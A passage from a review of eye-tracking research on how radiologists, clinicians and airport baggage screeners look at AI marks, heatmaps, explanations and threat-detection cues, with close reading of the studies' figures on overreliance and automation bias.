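| Decision (more than 1,000 ms) | 94 | 81 |

Search and recognition errors fell by about half, but decision errors fell by only about a seventh, as one would expect if marks mainly help radiologists notice things. However, the differences in the shares of the three error types could be due to chance, and the time threshold separating recognition errors from decision errors may exaggerate the pattern. If a mark holds a radiologist's gaze for an extra half second, a miss can be counted as a decision error instead of a recognition error even though she recognised nothing more.

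### When less searching is efficient

A radiologist with five seconds to spare should spend them where they are most likely to improve her decision. For example, if the AI has marked a spot with a 20% chance of being cancer, and five more seconds there would raise her chance of recognising a cancer by 10 percentage points, she would find 0.02 extra cancers per case on average. If the unmarked tissue has a 0.1% chance of containing a cancer, and five seconds there would find half of such cancers, she would find only 0.0005 extra cancers per case, one-fortieth as many.

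But if the AI misses enough cancers that the chance of one in the unmarked tissue is above 4%, the five seconds are better spent on that tissue. Whether lower coverage is efficient therefore depends mainly on how often the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, which gaze data can't show.

On its own, the AI in the 2025 study had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe remarked that the radiologists could have trusted it more. Even with the AI, they may have searched more than its accuracy required.

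But the results don't show that narrower search caused the improvement. In the thesis's figures for each of the 12 radiologists, the change in coverage was almost unrelated to the change in AUC (a correlation of about −0.02). The radiologist whose AUC rose most, from 0.90 to 0.97, covered slightly more of the breast with AI. With only 12 people, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, but the radiologists may have made better decisions simply because they saw the AI's scores.

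We also can't tell from these results what would happen in ordinary screening. According to Wolfe's editorial, as reported by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, about 0.4% of women in North American screening have cancer, compared with half in this study. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists who see hundreds of normal cases in a row might reduce their search of unmarked tissue much further than they did here.

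### Cancers that the AI missed

To rule out overreliance, researchers need the same radiologists to read images of cancers that the AI failed to mark, both with and without its help. If the radiologists find as many cancers with AI, the tissue they skipped probably didn't matter. If they find fewer, their gaze can help explain why. Fewer looks at the cancers would suggest that they narrowed their search, while equally long looks would suggest that they saw the cancers but dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

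In the 2025 study, the AI put none of the 75 cancers in its lowest risk category and only four in the next one up. Radiologists recalled those four women in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it, a difference too small to interpret.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) deliberately included many AI errors. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

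For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 cancers to between 5 and 6. This is strong evidence of overreliance, because the readers had found many of these cancers without help. However, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was wrong too often for the figures to apply to ordinary practice.

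The change in gaze was much smaller. Readers made 0.44 fixations a second on these cases with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Both figures are far below the usual three a second, so the researchers presumably counted only some fixations. Over 30 seconds, the difference is about one fixation. A 6% reduction seems unlikely to almost halve the number of cancers found, unless most of the lost fixations would have been on the cancers. Or readers may often have looked at the cancer but given it less weight because it had no mark. An overall fixation rate can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of search, recognition and decision errors could help.

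False marks did less harm. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% in the cases with a false mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI and only two did with it. The AI gave its three marks scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Such low scores may have reassured the readers, which would mean they relied on the AI here too, but with a better result.

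Readers' average fixation was also slightly shorter in the cases with false marks, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. Taib and colleagues took this as a sign of a quicker, more superficial review (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). They also reported that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers fixated. Although everyone used the AI in the second session, this makes practice a less likely explanation for the changes, because practice should have affected all cases.

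If omissions do more harm than false marks, developers could lower the threshold so that the AI marks more spots. But readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Some of that difference may be because cases with many marks are harder, but a radiologist who has to dismiss several false marks will also have less time for the rest of the breast.

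### The opposite result on chest X-rays

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. Matsumoto and colleagues placed the boxes themselves to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists those figures. The researchers analysed gaze only for the 96 images in which a box correctly marked a nodule.

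| | Mammograms, Gommers and colleagues | Chest X-rays, Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the marks appeared | When the reader clicked | From the start |
| First session | Without AI | With boxes |
| Reading time | No clear change | 4.9 s longer |
| Time on the lesion | 1.0 s longer | 1.3 s longer |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | No clear change | 1.3 s shorter |
| Coverage | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% | Rose by 10.5 percentage points |

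Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of marks on search depends on the type of image and the task. The software's stated reliability may also matter, because radiologists who know that it misses one nodule in five have a good reason to examine the rest of the lungs.

The order of the sessions is a simpler explanation. In both studies, coverage was lower the second time the radiologists saw the images. They may have searched less then, with or without marks, because they were used to the task or remembered some of the images. This could have made AI seem to reduce search in one study and increase it in the other. Session order can't explain everything, because the mammogram readers spent longer on the cancers in their second session. Future studies should have half of the readers start with AI and half without it.

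The two coverage figures also measure different things. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted those that the gaze path, plus a margin on either side, crossed, so a long path raises coverage even if the eyes rarely stop. Their readers took longer when the boxes were shown, so the path had more time to spread.

### Differences between radiologists

Marks seem to change how even experienced radiologists search. In the mammogram study, the seven radiologists with at least ten years of experience reduced their coverage by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the five with less. The time they spent looking at the cancer also rose more, by 1.3 seconds compared with 0.6. With so few people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. AI improved accuracy by about the same amount in both groups.

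The three chest radiologists differed much more. Radiologist 2 adopted the software's answer in 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the other two. The table gives the number of correct answers in the two groups of 12 images where the software made a single kind of error.

| | Nodule with no box: without boxes | Nodule with no box: with boxes | False box on a normal image: without boxes | False box on a normal image: with boxes |
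|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 10 |

In the column headings, "with boxes" means the session with the software on. Both kinds of error badly misled Radiologist 2, but the other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked nodules with the software on than off.

Radiologist 2 also searched least. On images with correct boxes, this reader took a median of 5 seconds and covered 53% of the lungs, whereas the others took 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74 to 86%. From gaze on cases where the software was right, one could therefore identify the reader who would follow it when it was wrong. That would be very useful if it held for more people, because a good system is usually right. But this radiologist was also the fastest without boxes, at about 4 seconds, so the short viewing times may reflect a hurried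 style that makes any advice hard to check.

### Marks from the start or after an unaided search

If marks draw attention away from the rest of the image, one remedy is to let radiologists search before they see the marks. The US Food and Drug Administration required this order for CAD. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman have suggested that it has its own drawback, however, so an unaided first look isn't necessarily safer. A reader who knows that marks are coming may also take her first search less seriously.

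When the marks appear seems to affect where radiologists look first. When boxes were on the chest X-rays from the start, readers looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner. When mammogram readers had to click to see the marks, they looked at the cancer no sooner than without AI. Gommers infers that these readers began with their usual search and turned to the marked regions only after clicking.

The radiologists' coverage fits this account. They covered 7.5% of the breast before showing the marks and 4.7% afterwards. If these figures come from the same readings as the overall 9.5%, the second stage added only about 2 percentage points of new tissue, and the radiologists had already examined more than half of the tissue they covered in that stage. Using the marks this way is sensible if the first search was thorough. That isn't clear, because the overall risk category was on the screen from the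 start, and a low one may have led them to search less before they saw any marks.

None of this is a direct comparison, since the images, readers and software all differed. Drew and colleagues didn't provide one either, because they compared each way of showing marks only with no marks. Gommers has since had nine radiologists read 150 mammograms without AI, with marks on request and with marks from the start, in an order that varied between readers. Both AI conditions showed the AI's overall category immediately. She recorded the radiologists' eye movements and plans to analyse them next. For the 48 cases that the AI scored badly, AUC fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with marks from the start, so hiding the marks until a click did not clearly protect readers from the AI's errors. The eye-movement recordings may show whether the radiologists had searched the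 unmarked tissue before they clicked and still let the AI's answer override what they saw.

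## How clinicians look at AI recommendations, heatmaps and explanations

Many medical AI systems explain their conclusions. The explanation may be a coloured overlay on the image, a confidence score, a list of the measurements that counted most, or a few sentences of text. Developers hope these explanations will help clinicians reject bad advice. For that to work, a clinician has to look at the explanation, notice that it doesn't fit the patient, and act on the mismatch.

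A clinician might ignore the AI's explanation, or study it so closely that she neglects other findings. Gaze can help to distinguish these outcomes, though each gaze pattern can also have a harmless cause or be misleading.

| Outcome | What the tracker should record | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the explanation | Few or no fixations on it | Taking in a large heatmap with peripheral vision |
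| It draws her gaze away from other findings | Less time on raw data that the explanation doesn't mention | Sensibly spending less time on normal areas |
| It leads her to inspect the relevant evidence | Looks at the explanation, then at the evidence it names | Uncertainty about a difficult image |

### How software draws a saliency heatmap

A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image most influenced a model's output. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small square of the image, run the model again, and see how far its score falls. For square *i* of image *x*, the influence is

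R(i) = f(x) − f(x with square i covered)

where f is the model's score for the diagnosis. Suppose the score for fluid around the lungs is 0.90. If it falls to 0.40 when the software covers the base of the left lung, that square has an influence of 0.50 and appears in red. If covering the shoulder lowers the score only to 0.88, the shoulder stays nearly colourless.

Running the model hundreds of times is slow, so most methods work from its internal calculations. Grad-CAM, a common one, computes how much a small change in each of the model's internal feature maps would alter the score, then adds up the maps, weighted by those amounts. *Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) used a different type of model for retinal scans. The model divides each scan into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and combines information from them using numerical weights, which engineers call attention. The software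 traces these weights through all the model's layers to estimate how much each square contributed.

The formula for R(i) includes the model's score but not the patient's true condition. A collapsed lung can whiten the same part of an X-ray as fluid does. If a model mistakes one for the other, its heatmap will probably highlight the base of the lung, as it would for a correct diagnosis. A doctor can reject the diagnosis if the red area is on the shoulder, but if it is in a plausible place, she still has to examine what is there. One of the eye doctors who tried the retina system complained, "Just telling me where to look isn't enough".

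Heatmaps are often imprecise too. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps from a model for diagnosing a group of muscle diseases, and complained that the highlights were too broad or in the wrong place. On a scale where 1 is a complete match, the heatmaps scored between 0.05 and 0.41 against the radiologists' judgements, while the radiologists scored between 0.47 and 0.97 against reference outlines. Five of the seven said they fully distrusted the model. Clinicians who ignore heatmaps like these may be acting reasonably.

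### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice is dangerous. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examined each patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. The screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription.

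The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe for each doctor, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. Four explanations appeared at the same time, one in each corner of the screen:

- how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training

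Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. At the usual three fixations a second, 962 would fill the average 5.4-minute scenario, but the doctors also had to examine the patient in that time. The software probably split long looks into several fixations, so the difference between safe and unsafe advice is more trustworthy than the totals.

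Most of the extra fixations fell on the recommendation. The explanations averaged 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues concluded that explanations did not appear to protect doctors from unsafe advice, but they calculated that they had too few participants to detect such a difference.

The doctors looked at the explanations between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, after adjusting for how much of their view each one took up. The highest figure was for the past cases, which the doctors rated the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The past cases contained the most text, so doctors may have looked at them longer because they took longer to read. Across the experiment, how much doctors fixated on an explanation did not correlate with how useful they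 said it was.

To measure how far the advice moved each doctor, the researchers used

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (AI's dose − initial dose)

If a doctor first prescribes 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 200, the influence score is 0.25. These scores were not strongly related to the number of fixations, whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports the same experiment for all 38 doctors, including the 19 without usable gaze data. Doctors said they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If the 19 doctors with gaze data behaved like the full group, they would have let through only six or seven of their 38 unsafe recommendations, far too few to show whether attention to explanations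 helps doctors reject bad advice.

The doctors also looked at the chart and the monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. The researchers inferred that the doctors hadn't gone back to investigate why the advice might be wrong. However, every doctor had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they only needed to look at the recommendation to compare the AI's extreme figure with the dose they remembered. For such large errors, this check usually worked. More doctors might have gone back to the chart if the error had been subtler.

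The explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment could therefore test whether unsafe advice leads doctors to look at the explanations, but it was a poor test of whether they can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared AI diagnoses given with and without an explanation. Dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images of skin, half showing melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which described the supporting features in words and outlined them on the image.

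Among the 76 dermatologists in the accuracy analysis, balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of melanomas and moles they classified correctly) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. With eight images of each type, one more correct answer adds 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice or memory of the images may account for some of the improvement.

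About two-thirds of the dermatologists took part at home with a webcam tracker. The other 25 wore tracking glasses. Both groups made more fixations on cases where they ended up disagreeing with the AI:

| Average fixations per case | Diagnosis only: agreed | Diagnosis only: disagreed | With explanation: agreed | With explanation: disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 8.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
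| Tracking glasses | 19.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

The webcam recorded far fewer fixations but showed the same pattern, which is the kind of group comparison that webcams can support.

Chanda and colleagues took the extra fixations as a sign that disagreement increased cognitive load. They suggest that dermatologists who disagreed went back over details or searched for inconsistencies. That would be verification, but uncertainty or a difficult lesion could also produce more fixations. Difficulty probably wasn't the main reason. The researchers scored each image's difficulty by how much the dermatologists disagreed with one another, and the score's correlation with fixations was only 0.14 without explanations and 0.01 with them.

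The fixation counts cover the whole case, so it is also unclear whether the extra fixations were on the lesion or the explanation. Explanations raised the count even when dermatologists agreed with the AI, as one would expect if they were reading the added text. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases.

More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, with a correlation of −0.44 in the first phase and −0.31 in the second. Software that treated few fixations as a sign of careless checking would therefore flag many experts.

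### Text and confidence scores

The chest X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can lead people to look back at the raw data. Half the participants could open an explanation card that named a part of the X-ray to inspect and described signs of fluid to look for there. The card contained no heatmap, confidence score or second diagnosis. The AI's output, the card and the X-ray were in separate parts of the screen, so the researchers could tell which one a participant was looking at.

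| When the AI was wrong | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between the AI's output and the X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Moves per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Time on the X-ray | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Wrong advice followed | 48.8% | 43.5% |

The card had less effect on these moves and on time spent on the X-ray when the AI was right, so it seems to have encouraged checking mainly where the image and the advice conflicted. It didn't reduce the share of time participants spent on the X-ray, which suggests it didn't draw their attention away from the image as a whole, but they could still have neglected parts of the X-ray that the card left out. A researcher could test this by adding a second abnormality that the card doesn't mention and comparing how often people look at it with and without the card.

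The change in decisions was much smaller than the change in gaze. Participants made about 40% more gaze shifts between the advice and the image, but still followed the wrong advice in more than two-fifths of trials. Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved diagnosis.

Confidence scores are harder to study with gaze because a person can read "92%" in a single fixation. The time they then spend on the raw data is more informative. If the scores are accurate, it makes sense to spend less time checking the data after a high one, since the advice is less likely to be wrong. But in a web experiment on breast cancer with 28 healthcare professionals, reported in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that high scores increased trust and led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses. Low scores made participants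 slower and less likely to agree with the AI. The experiment didn't record gaze, so it's unclear whether they spent the extra time examining the evidence or hesitating.

People can also trust other kinds of explanation too much. DHInsights (2026) describes an experiment in which primary-care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions, where explanations sometimes did more harm than good. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the researchers compared confidence scores alone with similar images, heatmaps and plain-language text. Eye tracking in a task like this could show whether the people who were misled had stopped examining the lesion or had examined it and still believed the explanation.

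### When the heatmap covers the image

A heatmap usually lies on top of the image it explains, so one fixation lands on both the explanation and the raw data. A box drawn around a nodule creates the same problem. In the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the lesion area was the box plus a small margin, so nobody can tell how much of the extra viewing time went to the nodule and how much to the box.

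Showing the plain image in one panel and the heatmap in another lets an eye tracker record when the doctor looks from one to the other and how long she spends on the plain image. But if the heatmap covers a full copy of the image, time on that panel is still ambiguous, because she could be examining either the colours or the lung beneath them. Placing the colours over a simple outline of the chest avoids this. She then has to remember the location and find it on the plain image, which takes more effort and may discourage her from checking.

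If the doctor can switch the heatmap on and off, the researcher can divide the doctor's gaze data into the periods before she first saw the heatmap, while it was on, and after she turned it off.

Li and colleagues let ten trainee eye doctors turn a heatmap on and off while reading scans. The trainees usually formed an opinion from the scan before turning the heatmap on. Their accuracy was 93% before they had the heatmap and 89% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, and they worked no faster with it. In a later experiment, one trainee complained that the heatmap was already on when the scan appeared, and switched it off to form an independent opinion first.

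When users can turn the heatmap on or off, those who open it may differ from those who don't, or they may open it only for hard cases. Researchers still need to randomly assign which cases have a heatmap to measure the heatmap's effect on gaze.

### Does overlap with a heatmap show good reasoning?

Researchers often compare a heatmap with a map of where experts looked. *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2025 review of 41 studies, presents such comparisons as a way to show that a model's decisions align with experts' decisions. Others might use the same comparison to judge the clinician, assuming that someone who looks where the model responded is reasoning well.

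To make a gaze map, software places a blurred spot at each fixation and makes it stronger the longer the fixation lasted. *GazeVaLM* (2026), a collection of gaze recordings from 16 radiologists, uses this method. A simple measure of overlap divides both maps into regions, takes the smaller of the two shares in each region, and adds them up:

| | Left lung base | Right lung base | Heart | Elsewhere | Total |
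|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's gaze | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Heatmap | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Smaller share | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 80% |

Much of the overlap between a heatmap and a doctor's gaze may come from viewing habits unrelated to the patient. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read the same 41 chest X-rays. The published version, *Seeing through experts' eyes*, divides each X-ray into 16 squares and reports that the radiologists consistently looked longest at the four in the centre, over the lungs and heart. Any heatmap concentrated on the middle of the chest will overlap with gaze like this. A fairer measure subtracts the doctor's average overlap with heatmaps from other patients. If the overlap is 80% and that average is 72%, only 8 percentage points are specific to this X-ray.

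Competent radiologists can also look in quite different places from one another. The average correlation between the radiologists' gaze paths was 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Gaze may also depend on the task. The radiologists in *GazeVaLM* viewed the same images once to diagnose them and once to judge whether they were real or AI-generated, so researchers can test how much the overlap changes with the task.

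Sometimes the overlap is there by design. Li and colleagues trained their model to match the gaze of eight retina specialists by minimising

loss = diagnostic error + α × mismatch between the heatmap and expert gaze

where α sets how much the mismatch counts. In one test, adding the gaze term raised the model's AUC from 0.95 to 0.98, which suggests that the places experts look at contain useful information. But once a model has learned to imitate expert gaze, a heatmap that resembles it is no longer independent evidence that the model reasons like an expert.

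Results from the ten trainees are also evidence against judging clinicians by how closely their gaze overlaps with a heatmap. Li and colleagues measured the mismatch between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two maps are identical and grows as they differ. It rose from 3.00 before the trainees had the heatmap to 3.17 while they could use it and 3.28 afterwards, with no clear change in diagnostic accuracy. Some of the last increase may have come from faster reading, because the time per eye fell from 20 seconds to 14 and fewer fixations make a patchier gaze map.

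Overlap between gaze and heatmap is even harder to interpret when the clinician can see the heatmap, because bright colours attract the eye whether or not she agrees with the AI. Gaze recorded before the heatmap appears is better evidence of independent agreement. Overlap also doesn't show whether a diagnosis is right. Two doctors can look at the same part of the lung for the same time, and so have identical overlap with the heatmap, while one concludes that it contains fluid and the other that it has collapsed.

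Researchers could distinguish following from checking by sometimes placing the heatmap over normal tissue when there is a real abnormality elsewhere. Doctors who trust the heatmap will look mainly at the highlighted tissue, so their gaze will overlap closely with it. Those who check will probably look there briefly, find nothing, and search the rest of the image, so in this test lower overlap would be a sign of better reasoning.

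## Gaze of airport baggage screeners using automated threat detection

Airport security screeners inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. Many airports allow them at most 15 seconds per bag. A screener who suspects a threat sends the bag for a second inspection, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive. Real threats are extremely rare, so airports project recorded images of weapons and bombs onto the X-rays of real bags. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that these images and undercover tests raise the share of bags with an apparent threat to 2–4%.

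Many airports have software that puts a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Current systems mark 75 to 90% of bombs and raise a false alarm on 6 to 20% of harmless bags. A frame around one item is a direct cue. An indirect cue, such as a coloured border around the whole image, warns that the bag may contain a threat without showing where.

A direct cue should draw the screener's eyes to the marked item early and hold them there, leaving less time for the rest of the bag. An indirect cue gives a warning without marking an item, so the screener still has to search, but may search longer after a warning and stop sooner without one. Direct cues should therefore mainly affect where screeners look, while indirect cues should mainly affect how much of the bag they cover.

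### Learning to recognise knives

In 2004, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, tracked the eyes of 16 young adults who searched X-rays of cluttered bags for knives without an aid. Each completed five sessions of 300 bags, and a fifth of the bags contained a knife. The share of knives they found, or hit rate, rose from 71% in the first session to 80% in the fourth. Gaze data make it possible to split the hit rate into two parts:

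hit rate = f × h₁ + (1 − f) × h₀

Here f is the probability of fixating the knife, h₁ is the hit rate when people fixated it, and h₀ is the hit rate when they didn't. Between the two sessions, h₁ rose from 77% to 89%. The changes in f (from 69% to 66%) and h₀ (from 54% to 61%) were small enough to be due to chance. For every 100 bags with a knife, these figures give roughly the following results:

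| | First session | Fourth session |
|---|---|---|
| Fixated and found | 53 | 59 |
| Fixated and missed | 16 | 7 |
| Not fixated but found | 17 | 21 |
| Not fixated and missed | 14 | 13 |

Practice made people better at recognising the knives they looked at, but did not make them more likely to look at a knife. They reached the knife after 2.0 eye movements instead of 2.8, but they also cleared harmless bags in 2.1 seconds instead of 3.9, so they were probably just searching less carefully. The experimenters had placed the knives at random, so people could learn little about where to look.

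In the fifth session, the experimenters switched to a different set of knives, and h₁ fell to 85%. The skill was therefore partly specific to the knives people had practised on.

By the fourth session, people hadn't looked at most of the knives they missed. A mark showing where to look might therefore help practised searchers more than beginners, who more often look at a knife without recognising it.

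People also found more than half of the knives they never fixated. They weren't just guessing, because they reported a knife in only 4 or 5% of harmless bags. The knives were about 3 to 6 degrees of visual angle long, so peripheral vision was often enough. Someone may therefore have checked an item without looking directly at it, at least if the item is large and has a familiar shape.

### Marking one item or flagging the whole bag

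In *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, Goh (2005) recorded eye movements with direct and indirect cues. The direct cue was a green circle around a possible threat, and the indirect cue was a green border around the image. Participants screened bags first with the aid and then without it, while a control group had no aid in either session.

People with the circle spent longer inspecting the threat than people with the border, as expected. They may have examined it more carefully, or reached it sooner and had more time left for it. In the second session, people who had used an aid did better than the control group, especially those who had used the more reliable circle. Goh suggests that their longer looks had helped them learn to recognise threats. But long looks at correctly marked threats don't show whether people neglected the rest of the bag.

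Other comparisons of the two cues rely on detection rates. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, tested 140 people and found that direct cues were clearly better for both detection and speed. Letting people choose the type of cue brought no benefit. People may have responded faster because they found the marked threat sooner, because they searched less of the rest of the bag, or both.

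Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, describe an experiment in which Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan had students search greyscale images for knives. Direct cues, which marked a spot on the image, helped the students, but they missed most of the knives when the cue marked something else. That result doesn't show whether they failed to look at the knife or looked at it without recognising it.

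For indirect cues, the closest evidence on search comes from mouse movements. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, showed 45 novices each bag for a fifth of a second, then covered it except for a small window that they moved with the mouse. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a threat. With the aid, people uncovered less of the image when there was no threat, which is consistent with giving up sooner after an all-clear. However, the aid missed only two threats per person, too few to show whether the shorter searches were harmful, and people may search differently when they have to move a mouse.

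Researchers in other fields have used eye tracking to compare the two kinds of cue. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) treats highlights in the wrong place separately from the AI's misses and false alarms, a distinction that also matters in baggage screening.

### What gaze could show about three failures

In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, professional screeners looked for bombs hidden in laptops and other electronic devices. The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. Screeners dismissed 42% of the correct marks when the device was alone in a tray and 54% when it was in a packed bag. If they had sent every marked item for a second inspection, they would have caught at least 75% of the bombs. At the reported rates, they caught about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags.

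The researchers attribute the dismissals to a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones. If so, an eye tracker should record only brief looks at many of the dismissed marks. Long looks would suggest that screeners had examined the device but couldn't recognise it as a bomb. Difficulty recognising bombs must explain at least some of the dismissals, because the group with packed bags dismissed more correct marks than the other group despite having the same number of false alarms. Better training might help screeners recognise bombs, but getting them to stop ignoring alarms would require software that raises fewer false ones.

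The screeners also missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags, which the researchers attributed to overreliance on the aid. But a group that screened trays without an aid found fewer bombs overall than the group with one, so the unaided group must have missed about half or more. The unmarked bombs may simply have been hard to see. It would be better evidence of overreliance if people with the aid looked at the same bombs for less time than people without it.

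Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, gave 120 students a threat-detection aid whose false marks fell either on objects shaped like a gun or knife or on objects that looked nothing like one. Students whose aid made the plausible errors agreed with 79% of all marks, compared with 70% for the others, and were worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Explaining beforehand why the software might fail didn't improve detection.

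Many airport machines show each bag from two angles about 90 degrees apart, and an object that looks like a knife from one angle may be obviously harmless from the other. Gaze transitions between the two views of a marked object would therefore suggest that the screener was checking it, while a decision after looking at only one view would suggest a weaker check. A weak check may be good enough, since accepting a false mark usually leads only to an unnecessary second inspection.

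The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues tested whether screeners miss an unmarked threat while inspecting a marked item. It involved 112 professional screeners, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. The simulated aid searched only for explosives. It marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on 7% of the other bags. The false alarms were all on harmless bags for one group, all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for a second, and split equally between the two for a third.

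Screeners in all three groups found 90 to 93% of the bombs, but those whose aid sometimes marked the wrong item in a bag with a weapon found about 8 percentage points fewer knives. In the second group, half of the bags with knives had a misplaced mark. If the whole loss came from those bags, the marks lowered detection in them by about 16 points. Only a quarter of the bags with knives had a misplaced mark in the mixed group, yet its screeners found no more knives than the second group. The researchers suggest that the second group may have learned that a false mark meant the bag held another threat, a rule that didn't work for the mixed group.

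They also suggest that screeners may stop searching after they inspect a misplaced mark, and recommend eye tracking to test this. If the screener decides soon after looking at the mark and never looks near the knife, she probably stopped searching early because of the mark. If she looks at the mark until the 15 seconds are nearly over, she probably ran out of time to search the rest of the bag. If she does look at the knife, the miss is a recognition or decision error, as in radiology. Response times didn't differ clearly between the groups, which counts slightly against the idea that misplaced marks end the search early. Screeners miss some knives even without a misplaced mark, so the researcher would also need gaze data from other screeners who saw the same bags without the mark.

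Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm for a second inspection, while screeners continue to search the image for other threats. Under that rule, the relevant measure of complacency is how a screener looks at the rest of the bag. Ignoring the marked item isn't complacent, because the bag will be inspected whatever she thinks of the mark.

### Students, professionals and rare threats

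In one study, an automated aid improved threat detection for students but not for professional screeners. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Half of each group had an aid that was 75% reliable and could switch between direct cues, indirect cues and none. The researchers measured detection with d′, which scores how well people distinguish bags with a threat from bags without one, where 0 means guessing. Students with the aid scored 1.49, and those without it scored 1.15. Screeners scored about 2.3 with or without the aid.

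Yet the screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's warnings and the students with only 58%. The researchers suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions, while students based their decisions on it. As in the task with coloured cubes, agreement doesn't show who was relying on the aid. Gaze might show this, because screeners who wanted confirmation would probably search the bag themselves before settling on the marked item, whereas students who wanted guidance would probably look straight at it.

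Threats are also much more common in these experiments than at airports:

| Study | Participants | Bags with a threat | Was gaze recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and colleagues | 16 young adults | 20% | Yes, but there was no aid |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2019 | 30 screeners, 31 students | 50% | No |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2020 | 120 students | 50% | No |
| Rieger and colleagues | 45 novices | 50% | No, mouse movements only |
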